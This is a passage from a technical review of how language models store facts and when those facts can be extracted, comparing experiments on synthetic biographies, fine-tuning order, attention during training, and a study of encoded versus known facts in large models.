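*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to the biography setting because its model also learned its facts from synthetic text. In pretraining, explicit grammatical cues indicated which attribute to give. After fine-tuning on some subjects, the model could instead infer this from examples in the prompt, even for held-out subjects. The paper's explanation is that every subject is linked to its attributes in the same way, so a route that works for some subjects works for the rest.

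Large models trained on ordinary text store their facts less uniformly. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish "active" facts, which a model can build on, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. They took 70 relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random label, so that every European place became "crab" and every Asian one "zebra". They fine-tuned 11 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the labels for some places and tested them on others. A model that learns to label Paris "crab" can label Munich correctly only by using what it already knows about the two cities.

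Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer off the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new labels at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, while the model's ability to recall the original fact correlated at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall, but recall's fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. The link remained after controlling for how often the subjects appear in pretraining text and for the number of subjects and answers.

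The models' mistakes gave similar evidence. After the researchers translated each wrong label back into an original answer, 21.5 percent of the errors matched one of the probe's top three answers for that subject, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the errors. For the pretrained model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5 and 7.3 percent.

This supports the third explanation, but only for some facts. Fine-tuning could build on a relation if the name already put the answers into the hidden state in a simple form, which is close to what Allen-Zhu and Li's name probe measures. But the design makes some agreement between the probe and the fine-tuned model likely, because both have to learn a grouping from some names and extend it to others. Mehri and Schütze also did not vary how readable a fact was and measure the effect on fine-tuning, so readability and fine-tuning success may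 share a common cause. Finally, their models had to assign new labels to stored facts, which is a different task from answering reworded questions about them.

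## Whether later training can recover facts stored in fixed wording

Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late to fix how a model stores facts, because 300,000 questions failed to make their fixed biographies extractable. Wu and colleagues made most of 100 memorized pairs retrievable by repeating one question about one pair eight times. The two findings contradict each other as general claims about language models, but they come from very different experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested a case between the two by teaching fixed biographies to models already trained on ordinary text.

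### The three designs

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the start | Random weights, 124 million parameters | Pretrained, 2.8 to 4 billion | Pretrained, 1.5 billion |
| Facts | 600,000 (six for each of 100,000 people) | 60,000 (six for each of 10,000 people) | 100 for each of five relations |
| Between the name and the fact | Up to five other attributes | Up to five other attributes | One token, [X] |
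| Passes over the text | About 540 | About 22 (Llama) | 20 |
| Later training | 300,000 questions about half the people | 30,000 questions about half the people | One question about an author, eight times |
| A correct answer | Matches exactly | Matches exactly | Appears within 50 tokens |
| Accuracy on held-out facts | 9.7% | 35.9% (Llama), 10.5% (Pythia) | 76% (authors, reworded questions) |

The figure of 22 passes is an estimate from the 6,820 updates that Zhang and colleagues report for the Llama model, assuming 32 biographies per update.

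Wu and colleagues' scoring is the most lenient of the three. On their strictest measure, the same model assigned the right author an average probability of 36 percent directly after a reworded question. This isn't directly comparable with exact matching, but it suggests that lenient scoring accounts for part of the gap between 9.7 and 76 percent.

### Differences that could explain the disagreement

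Wu and colleagues' Qwen model could already answer questions in English, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had never read a question before fine-tuning and had to store 600,000 facts instead of a few hundred. These differences could contribute to the failure only in combination with fixed text, because the same small model, also starting from random weights, learned the same 600,000 facts from varied biographies and then answered 96.6 percent of questions about held-out people.

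The text between the name and the fact is a better candidate explanation. In the rote pairs, only the name identifies the object, whereas in Anya's fixed biography, four other identifying attributes come before the employer.

The token [X] may also make the later step easier than ordinary wording would. In one control, Wu and colleagues replaced [X] with a normal sentence pattern during the rote phase and then trained the model on a second pattern. The model learned to answer in the second pattern but lost much of its accuracy on the first, and its generation accuracy on reworded prompts fell noticeably. So even without competing keys, facts stored in a normal sentence seem harder to retrieve with new wordings than facts stored with a meaningless token. The biographies consist entirely of normal sentences, and the sentence that states an employer differs from person to person.

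### A fixed biography learned by a pretrained model

The explanations lead to different predictions for a case that neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Wu and colleagues tested. In it, an already pretrained model memorizes fixed six-sentence biographies and then trains on questions about half the people.

| Proposed cause of the failure | Prediction for this case |
|---|---|
| Earlier attributes take the place of the name | Good answers about the birth date, worse ones with each later sentence |
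| The model had no experience with questions | Good answers about all six attributes |
| The model had to store too many facts | Better answers about every attribute as the number of people falls |

Zhang and colleagues' experiment tests this case, and their Llama model fits the first prediction best. Its accuracy on held-out people fell steadily from questions about the birth date to questions about the employer. A model that only lacked practice with questions would not show this decline, since the questions all look similar.

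Pretraining did help Llama, though, which did much better than Allen-Zhu and Li's model on birth dates and birth cities. One possible reason is its experience with questions. Another is that Llama had read about many real people in varied wording and may have carried over a tendency to store facts under names. Pythia's result is harder to explain. Pythia was also pretrained, but it got only 9.2 percent of birth dates right, and none of the three explanations predicts failure on the attribute that directly follows the name.

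The experiment is also evidence against the number of facts being the cause. Zhang and colleagues used a population ten times smaller than Allen-Zhu and Li's, and accuracy on later attributes was still low. A smaller population makes the competing keys stronger, because a larger share of people have a birth date that nobody else shares. About 86 percent do among 10,000 people, compared with about 23 percent among 100,000. If earlier attributes are the cause, reducing the number of people should not make the facts in a fixed biography easier to retrieve.

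Zhang and colleagues used probes to test more directly which words the model uses. They compared how accurately a probe could read a person's job after the whole preceding biography and after only the name and a phrase such as "was involved in work as". With the shorter input, the probe reached 81.6 percent of its full-biography accuracy for the mixed Llama model and 47.8 percent for the two-stage model.

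Even that figure may overstate what the two-stage model learned from the biographies. The test people were a random sample of all 10,000, and the model had trained on questions about half of the 10,000. Those questions directly teach it to find the job from the name. A ratio near one half is roughly what would result if the short input worked for the people in that half and almost nobody else. Separate figures for the two halves would show whether this happened.

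### Questions before the documents

*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence on timing. The researchers continued training Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model, on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023 films. The test covered 256 articles, and another 1,720 came with roughly 8,500 training questions written by a language model. The researchers varied which material Llama-2 trained on and in what order, and scored answers by exact match. No version trained on the test questions.

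| Training material, in order | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then training questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and training questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Training questions, then test articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Training questions, then their articles, then test articles | 32.5% | 54.6% |
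| Training questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| No new training, article included in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Training on the questions after the articles added only 2.7 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. Training on questions and their articles before the test articles added 17.8 and 21.0 points, respectively, over training on the test articles alone. The smaller model did best, reaching 48.1 percent, when training started with a round of questions only.

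The two research groups interpret these numbers differently. Jiang and colleagues say their result differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's because later training on questions did help, and they suggest that Llama-2 had already learned from its diverse training text to retrieve facts when asked. In a footnote to the 2024 version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li cite the same study as confirming their results on a pretrained model. Each interpretation has some support. The pretrained model could answer about 30 percent of questions, up from 9.5 percent at the start, but training on questions after the articles contributed very little to this gain.

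Jiang and colleagues also repeated the test articles during the question stage, in case the model was forgetting them. Accuracy was 30.2 percent, no better than without the repetition, while mixing all the material from the start gave 39.4 percent. The model's loss on the repeated articles was already close to zero, so training on them again probably changed its weights too little to alter how it had stored them. This is the strongest evidence that later training can fail to make stored facts retrievable, even in a pretrained model. However, they tried only one pass over the questions in this condition, because more passes usually lowered accuracy.

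The articles resemble the fixed biographies. The sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" comes in the middle of the article on *Oppenheimer* and doesn't mention the film, just as the sentence about Anya's employer doesn't mention her name. Jiang and colleagues argue that the model has to work out from the context which film the sentence is about. The earlier text also gives the director and the leading actor, which could serve as competing keys, but the study didn't test this.

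The benefit of practicing on questions carried over to other subjects. The smaller model was trained on questions and articles from outside the film domain, then on bioS biographies. It answered 58.1 percent of questions about the people in the biographies, compared with 29.6 percent without the earlier practice. The paper describes these texts only as bioS biographies, so each person may have had one version or several. Either way, the gain can't come from having seen questions about invented people, because the practice material contained none.

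Jiang and colleagues found that training on questions before the documents that answer them works better than the reverse order. When they grouped the three repetitions of each item, questions first gave 38.2 percent and documents first gave 27.2 percent. When they interleaved the items over three rounds, the difference shrank to 45.9 against 43.2 percent. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that training on facts before their consequences works better than the reverse. The two results agree if what matters is learning the fact first in a short form that contains the name. Feng and colleagues' short statement about where a person lives has this form. So do Jiang and colleagues' questions and answers, since "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" names the film and the article's sentence does not. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

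### Fine-tuning on strongly and weakly stored facts

Later training can also do harm, depending on which facts it uses. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* explains why with a one-layer model. Pretraining shows the model a subject, a relation and an answer, each as a single token. A later question consists of the subject's token s and a new token p that stands for the relation. The model gives each possible answer a score from

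α_s Wφ(s) + α_p Wφ(p), with α_s + α_p = 1

Here φ(s) and φ(p) are the fixed vectors of the two tokens, W is the matrix in which pretraining stores the facts, and the two α are the shares of attention that the model gives to each token. The *salience* of a fact with answer a is

S = φ(a)ᵀWφ(s)

which is the score that the name alone gives to the right answer. The researchers prove that the model answers wrongly when its attention on the name falls to d/S or less, where d is a constant. If d were 2, for example, a fact with a salience of 10 would survive until attention on the name fell to 0.2, but a fact with a salience of 2.5 would be lost at 0.8.

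Fine-tuning moves the attention. Let f be the model's predicted probabilities for the question. The shift towards the name is proportional to

(φ(a) − f)ᵀWφ(s) − (φ(a) − f)ᵀWφ(p)

The expression is positive when the name contributes more to the right answer than the relation token does, and negative when it contributes less. Every question about the same relation contains p, so an update on one person also changes how much attention the model gives to everyone else's name. Training on enough questions about poorly stored facts can therefore reduce the model's attention to every name.

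The researchers tested this on Llama-2 7B. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into two training sets, one about well-known subjects and one about obscure ones. Both sets therefore covered the same relations and answers. The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Accuracy was 20.1 percent without fine-tuning, 37.4 percent after training on obscure subjects and 44.5 percent after training on well-known ones. The model trained on well-known subjects also had more attention on the names, as the theory predicts.

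Training on more questions did not always help. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama-2 scored 61.4 percent after training on the half it already did better on, and 58.8 percent after training on all of them.

Salience measures what the name contributes without any other context, so it is close to binding to the name. A model can recite Anya's biography perfectly while her employer has a low salience. If that happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, most of their 300,000 questions were about low-salience facts, and one question about a high-salience fact might well achieve more. The theory doesn't fit their results completely. After full fine-tuning, their model answered almost every question about the people in the question data, so it had not learned to ignore names. It had probably memorized those answers one by one.

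The effects of repetition also suggest that the key matters. In the simulations, more pretraining shrank the advantage of fine-tuning on well-known facts, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment, more rote passes improved answers to reworded questions. In both cases, only the name identifies the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest model, by contrast, still failed after 1,350 passes through the fixed biographies. Extra passes presumably strengthen whatever key the model already uses, which in a fixed biography need not be the name.

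### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would change only what comes before each fact. Researchers could train one group of models on fixed six-sentence biographies and another on the same six sentences as separate short texts, each beginning with the person's full name. Each fact would still have a single wording and appear equally often in training. GPT-2 small would suit this test because researchers can start from either weights pretrained on web text or random weights. The populations could range from 100 to 100,000 people.

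The researchers would first check that every model can recite its texts, then fine-tune it on questions about one person, about 50 people or about half the population. They would score exact answers about held-out people only, separately for each attribute. If competing keys are the cause, models trained on the separate sentences should answer well, and models trained on the six-sentence biographies should fail on every attribute except the birth date, regardless of population size or pretraining. If experience with questions is enough, the pretrained model should do well with both kinds of text. If the number of facts is the problem, models should do well with both kinds for 100 people and get worse as the population grows.

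Researchers should also ask the models trained on six-sentence biographies questions that leave out the name, such as "Which company employed the person born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied Communications at MIT?" They would fine-tune the models on such questions about half the people and test them on the other half. High accuracy would show that later training can recover the facts through the details the model stored them under, even if it can't through the name. Low accuracy would support Allen-Zhu and Li's stronger claim that the model stored the facts in too disorganized a way for later training to recover them.

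## Which changes to the text make a fact extractable

The five varied biographies that raised extractability from 9.7 to 96.6 percent differ from the fixed biography in both wording and sentence order. To separate the two effects, Allen-Zhu and Li built fifteen variants of the template text. They reworded the sentences, shuffled them, replaced every pronoun with the person's full name, or combined these changes. The model design and training settings stayed the same, so the model read about each person equally often in every variant.

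| Biographies of each person | Questions about held-out people answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One text, standard order | 9.7% |
| One text, random order | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Five different sentence orders helped more than five wordings, although neither was enough alone. Translation from English into French also raised accuracy, to about 40 percent, according to a footnote that doesn't give the number of texts per person. If the French text kept the sentence order, it was a thorough rewording, which would explain why it did about as well as five rewordings in English.

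Competing keys do not easily explain the gain from rewording alone. Anya's birth date, birth city, university and major come before her employer in all five versions, so the model can still predict the employer from them. The probes suggest that the gain was uneven across attributes. Before the text had given any attribute, they predicted the birth city correctly for 44.6 percent of people and the major for 42.0 percent, but the employer, which comes in the fifth sentence, for only 5.5 percent.

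### Why one random order hurts and several help

In the standard order, the birth date comes right after the name for everyone, and correct birth dates account for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. When each person has one text with the attributes in random order, no attribute has this advantage. The employer, for example, comes first for only a sixth of people, and for the rest it follows a combination of the other five attributes that varies from person to person.

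The model may therefore predict Anya's employer from her birth date and major, and another person's employer from a university and a birth city. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people would have to teach the model one way of getting from a name to an employer, but for most people no such link exists. I infer this from the design, since Allen-Zhu and Li say only that one random order makes extraction harder. Always giving the most common answer would score about 2.7 percent on average, so a model that scores 4.4 percent can extract almost nothing.

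With several orders, fewer and fewer attributes can serve as a constant substitute for the name. Suppose a person has M biographies in independent random orders. In any one of them, k particular attributes all come before the employer with probability 1/(k + 1). The probability that no attribute comes before the employer in every version is therefore

P(M) = Σ (−1)ᵏ C(5, k) / (k + 1)ᴹ, summed over k from 0 to 5

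where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other five attributes. P is 17 percent for one order, 41 percent for two and 88 percent for five. For these facts, the name is the only identifying information that comes first every time. The formula doesn't predict accuracy, because a model could still learn a different key for each version. But it shows why five orders can help so much when one order does not.

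When every text has the same order, models do better on birth dates, which suggests that a fact's position also matters. But Allen-Zhu and Li, like Zhang and colleagues, always put the birth date first in such texts, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the kind of fact. For example, none of the fifteen variants puts the employer first for everyone.

Some evidence suggests that birth dates are not inherently easy for models to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) trained models with 70 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with synthetic biographies. The models were less accurate on birth dates than on other attributes, which the researchers explain by the many possible combinations of day, month and year. The birth date's advantage in the fixed biographies therefore more likely comes from its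 position next to the name.

### Repeating the name and repeating the text

In the standard biography, the name appears only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li found that replacing the later pronouns with the full name also makes facts easier to extract. The table shows how often their position probe could identify the employer near the start of the biography, well before it appears in the text.

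| Text for each person | Name in the first sentence only | Name in every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed text | about 1% | about 53% |
| Two rewordings, standard order | 3.0% | 99.6% |
| Five rewordings, standard order | 5.5% | 98.1% |

Scores on this probe are only a rough guide to question accuracy. One random order, for instance, raised the probe's score but lowered the accuracy. Still, two rewordings with a repeated name scored higher in the table than five rewordings without it.

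Repeating the name probably helps because of where it now appears. In "Anya Briar Forger had a professional role at", the name is only a few words away from "Meta Platforms", and the sentence closely resembles a question about her employer. The earlier attributes remain in the text as competing keys, but the model no longer has to connect the employer to a name several sentences back. With a single fixed text, it can still learn the whole passage by rote, which may be why repeating the name makes the facts only partly extractable.

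Repeating the same text is no substitute for any of these changes. Allen-Zhu and Li found this with biographies of 100,000 people and report similar results from a follow-up study of storage capacity, which used 20 million people and models of up to 1 billion parameters. The follow-up lists training duration among the factors that affect how much knowledge a model can store, so longer training can help a model store more facts. But the models trained on fixed biographies had already stored the facts and still could not retrieve them.

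### The effect of other people's biographies

Most people are not famous enough to be described in many different ways on the web. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities. Each celebrity had five varied biographies, while each person in the original group still had one. They trained the model on both groups together, then on questions about celebrities only, and tested it on the original group.

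| Single biography of each tested person | Without celebrities | With celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Template text, one random order | 4.4% | 86.8% |
| Text written by Llama | 10.0% | 76.3% |

The text about the tested people was the same in both columns. Repetition cannot explain the gain either, because the celebrities' biographies outnumbered those of the tested people by five to one. If pretraining on the template text lasted as long as before, the model read each tested person's single biography only about 90 times instead of 540. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the original group instead of the celebrities gave nearly the same results.

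Accuracy still rose when the two groups' biographies had different formats, but less than when the formats matched. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by combining single biographies in the standard order with shuffled celebrity biographies, and single biographies that repeated the full name with celebrity biographies that gave it once. With Llama-written text that repeated the full name in both groups, accuracy reached 82.2 percent.

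A possible explanation is that the model learns to recognize the format. A shuffled celebrity biography has only a 1 in 720 chance of being in the standard order, so a text in that order is almost certainly about someone with a single biography. The model can process such texts separately, by predicting each attribute from the ones before it. A single text in random order looks just like one of a celebrity's five, so the model would likely process both the same way. This would also explain why one random order was the worst format without celebrities but gained so much with them.

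Ordinary text did not have the same effect as the celebrity biographies. The researchers replaced those biographies with 16 gigabytes of text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. This text made up half of the training sequences, alongside the Llama-written biographies. The model's English improved, but it still had trouble answering questions about the invented people.

Wikipedia contains many biographies of real people, so having biographies in the training data is not enough to make facts extractable. This makes it less certain that Zhang and colleagues' Llama model did fairly well on early attributes because its training data included text about real people. However, Llama had been trained on far more text, and it was trained on the invented biographies only afterwards.

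### How a model learns where to look

Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation of the celebrity effect, based on the order in which a model learns the parts of recall. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, they chose 20 of these for training and kept the other five for testing. Each time a person appears in training, the model gets a newly generated biography with the sentences in a new order. Each person has about 46 billion possible biographies, so the model practically never sees the same one twice.

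Zucchet and colleagues also varied the number of templates and turned shuffling off. Random order was crucial, and the model also needed some variety in wording. This is a little surprising given the probe scores for repeated names, because every sentence in their biographies already contains the full name. The difference may come from the test, which requires their model to complete sentences in patterns it has never seen for that person, without a trained probe.

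The model first learns how common each attribute value is, then plateaus, and only then connects people with their attributes. The same three phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even when a recurrent design, which reads text through a running summary, replaced attention.

The plateau lengthened as they raised the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000. One reason may be statistical, since the model needs several biographies of the same person to discover that the values belong to that person. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the model spends the plateau learning which words to attend to. Attention gives each position t a weighted average of vectors from the positions before it,

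o_t = Σ A_ts v_s

where v_s is the vector that position s passes on and A_ts is the attention weight from t to s. When the model predicts the wrong employer, the correction that reaches position s is

∂L/∂v_s = A_ts ∂L/∂o_t

so it is proportional to the attention weight. Suppose the model spreads its attention evenly over 80 tokens. A token of the name then receives one eightieth of the correction. If the model instead gave half of its attention to that token, the correction would be 40 times as large. Until the model attends to the name, it has little chance to store the employer there.

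To test this account, the researchers trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several stages. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but made the new model use the attention weights that a saved copy produced on the same texts, while it learned all the other weights itself. With attention weights from a copy saved after the plateau, the new model learned the facts with no plateau. Attention weights from the early copies, saved at 500 and 1,000 steps, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attends mainly to the words that identify the kind of attribute, which helps it guess common values but directs corrections away from the name.

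This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than the researchers' observation that attention to the name rises during the plateau. The intervention shows that suitable attention weights are enough to remove the plateau and that the model develops them before it learns most of the facts.

### Common and rare people

If attention to the name is a skill that carries over from one person to another, the model should learn it faster by seeing a few people often. To test this, the researchers ranked the population and drew the person at rank i with probability proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0, everyone is equally common. With α = 0.6 and 64,000 people, the most common person appears about 765 times as often as the least common.

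The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Greater imbalance lengthened it, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people. After the plateau, imbalance also lowers the average because the model does worse on the rarest people. The best overall distribution was therefore more uneven when the population was larger or training was shorter.

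A warm-up avoids much of this conflict. The model first trains on a subset of the people, which shortens the plateau, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, this gave 94.9 percent accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on only some of the people did much worse. A model trained on 83,000 people was 97.7 percent accurate on those people, which amounts to 63.3 percent accuracy on the full population.

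These runs also indicate how many times a model has to see a fact when the wording keeps changing. Each step contains 128 biographies, which gives the following averages.

| Run | Biographies read per person | Accuracy in new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Rare people in an uneven population of 128,000 | about 11 | around 50% |
| 128,000 people, with warm-up | about 16 | 94.9% |
| 83,000 equally common people | about 25 | 97.7% |

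The contrast with 540 readings of a fixed biography is large, but the comparison is limited because Zucchet and colleagues test with statements instead of questions and give the name six times in each biography. The table doesn't show a fixed threshold, since the warm-up run used only a few more biographies per person than the uneven run but did far better.

### Why other people's text helps

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the celebrities could shorten the plateau for everyone else. Their varied biographies strongly push the model to attend to names, and the same attention weights can then work for a person with only one biography. When the model reads "Meta Platforms" in that person's text, the training correction reaches the name, and the model stores the employer there. Without celebrities, the model lacks this attention pattern and can instead learn to predict the employer from nearby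 attributes.

Another experiment by Zucchet and colleagues fits this account. They divided 64,000 people into groups and trained the model on one group after another. It learned later groups more easily than earlier ones, until the falling learning rate slowed it down. The researchers attribute the easier learning to better attention weights, and confirmed this by transplanting those weights into a new model. Jang and colleagues found a similar result with invented countries. Their model could retrieve a new capital in several forms after training on those forms with other facts.

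The format effect also makes sense, because the model computes its attention weights from the text, so a way of reading shuffled biographies need not work on biographies in the standard order. The model may have learned from Wikipedia and the books to find names in sentences too unlike the invented biographies for that skill to carry over.

But the account is only partial, as Zucchet and colleagues say. They measured how quickly a model learns from text that is always new, and never repeated one fixed biography for anyone. In their runs, a small group of people who appeared often helped about as much as the smoother uneven distribution. They suggest that the effect may be larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment because the other people's biographies never vary. The attention weights would then both speed up learning and steer the model away from reciting the text without using the name. One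 could test this directly by transplanting the attention weights of a model trained with celebrities into one trained only on single biographies, and then asking the second model about the people.

### Adding new people after pretraining

A model with a shared way of finding facts can still be hard to teach new ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much from the new biographies. The collapse was worse with more new people. Some of the old knowledge survived, and with longer training the model began to learn about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of old knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

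As soon as a model learns facts about the people in its training data, it also begins to give confident wrong answers about people who are not in that data. It is less confident about them than about the people it was trained on, but it still does worse than a model that predicts only from how common each value is. One difficulty for fine-tuning is that it first has to undo these wrong guesses.

The attention weights hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model was still attending to the right tokens. The researchers suspected that the new facts were overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers. They tested this on a network with 256 hidden units and no attention, which learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. Adding new pairs caused the same collapse. This supports their explanation, but a network this small cannot show that feed-forward layers are the only cause in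 a language model.

Fine-tuning on people already in the training data did not cause this damage. In the uneven population of 128,000, further training on the rare people raised accuracy on them from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent without a sudden loss elsewhere. The question stage of the two-stage biography experiments also uses people the model has already seen. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' Llama model forgot so little of the biographies during that stage, while adding invented people to a trained model is much riskier.

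### How many versions are enough

The evidence most clearly supports using five versions of each biography, but only for small models that learn from biographies alone before they see any questions. How the versions differ also matters, because a model trained on five rewordings without shuffling was still wrong more often than right.

Two versions may be nearly enough if they differ in both wording and order. In models trained on such pairs, Allen-Zhu and Li could use a probe to predict the birth city, university and major almost perfectly before any attribute had appeared. The probe was correct on the employer for 93.3 percent of people and on the city of work for 90.2 percent. Adding the full name to every sentence raised accuracy for the employer to 99.7 percent. The researchers report that question accuracy rises with the number of versions, so extraction can work with fewer than five.

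One version of a text can be enough when other training data makes its facts extractable. This was true for people with a single text when the training data also included celebrities, but only if the formats matched. It was also largely true in mixed training, where varying the biographies added little.

These experiments do not measure how varying the wording of new facts affects extraction in models that have already trained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues taught such models only biographies with fixed wording, and Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the practice facts but not of the new facts they tested.

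## Whether large models trained on ordinary text show the same gap

It is not obvious whether the failure in the biography experiments should appear in the largest models, which are trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Few facts in ordinary text appear in only one wording. A famous person's birthplace turns up in encyclopedia entries, news stories, interviews and quiz questions, which supply both the varied wording and the questions that made Anya Briar Forger's attributes extractable. Even a fact with a single source could become easier to retrieve because of the rest of the text, as facts about people with one biography did when the training data also contained celebrities.

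But a Wikipedia article may be almost the only text about an obscure band, and websites that copy it repeat the same sentences, so its facts are nearly as fixed in wording as those in a fixed biography. Training on other text may not help much, since adding Wikipedia and books did little to improve retrieval of facts about the invented people in the Llama-written biographies.

Companies do not publish the training data of their strongest models, so outside researchers can test these models for the gap but cannot count how often a fact appeared in the training data, or in how many wordings.

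### Encoded and known facts in 13 models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They call a fact *encoded* if the model can supply it in its original context, and *known* if the model can answer several differently worded questions about it.

Their 2,150 facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other items that could serve as answers, and wrote the questions. An item qualified only if the text before it led to a single right answer that was hard to guess and would not change over time. The researchers used Google Search to check that each question had only one answer, and dropped any fact with a question that failed this check. They also inspected 237 facts by hand because the four strongest models had all failed at least one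 of the questions, and removed 43.

One of the facts concerns the band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again founded in Glasgow in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model encodes this, the researchers gave it the passage up to the word "bassist" and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist, because chat models do not always continue a text as expected. The passages have a median length of 100 words.

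Four questions, asked without showing the model the passage, test whether it knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to the article's and one in conversational English. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson helped to found.

Each model responded to each task eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses. If c responses to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

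g(q) = c / (c + i)

A fact is encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks, and known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions. The models did the passage tasks without reasoning, so that they could not work out the answer from other facts. They answered the questions both with and without reasoning. Encoding is a looser standard than memorization, because the model has to supply the right name but not reproduce the sentence.

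The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column shows the share of encoded facts that the model knows without reasoning, and the other columns show shares of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, not known even with reasoning | Known without reasoning, among encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
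| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 69% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

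GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, among the strongest available when the study appeared in February 2026, encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 encodes but fails to recall 33.7 percent of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 25.8 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models' errors now come mostly from failed retrieval and rarely from missing knowledge.

They also conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily retrieve them better. In their main example, Google's Gemma family of open models, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85 percent in the smallest model to 23 percent in the largest, while the share encoded but not recalled even with reasoning rises from 13 to 32 percent. The last column of the table suggests a different reading. The smallest model has few facts to fail on because it encodes so few, and it directly recalls only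 6 percent of those. The largest directly recalls 47 percent, so retrieval also improves with size in this family.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known. This difference alone would produce a gap. Suppose a model passes each of the six tasks with the same probability p, and that the outcomes are independent. The shares of encoded and known facts are then

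encoded = 1 − (1 − p)²

known = p⁴

With p = 0.9, the model encodes 99 percent of the facts and knows 66 percent, which is close to GPT-5's result. Yet this model answers questions exactly as well as it completes passages.

Real outcomes are not independent, since a model that can answer one version of a question can usually answer the other. If the two passage tasks always had the same outcome, and the two wordings of each question did too, the shares would be p and p², or 90 and 81 percent. The definitions could explain a modest part of the gap or almost all of it, depending on how strongly the outcomes agree. Calderon and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they changed the pass mark, even at 0.99, but they kept the one-of-two and four-of-four rules, so this check does not show how much of the gap those rules create.

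Much of the strictness of the full definition comes from the reversed questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, both reversed questions for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent. The direct questions are the closer match to the biography experiments, which asked for a person's attributes. Judged by those alone, GPT-5 fails to retrieve about 17 percent of its encoded facts without reasoning, about half the share under the full definition. The comparable failure rates in the biography experiments were about 90 percent for fixed biographies and 3 percent for varied ones.

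Guessing could inflate the number of facts counted as encoded. The passage about Love and Money implies that the answer is a bassist who played with certain Glasgow musicians in the mid-1980s. A model that has read about the Scottish music scene might name Paterson without having stored this fact. Such guesses don't work for the invented people, whose attributes are random, but Calderon and colleagues rely on having chosen facts that are hard to guess. One could measure the problem by giving the models passages from pages written after their training ended, where any successes would have to come from guessing or from other sources.

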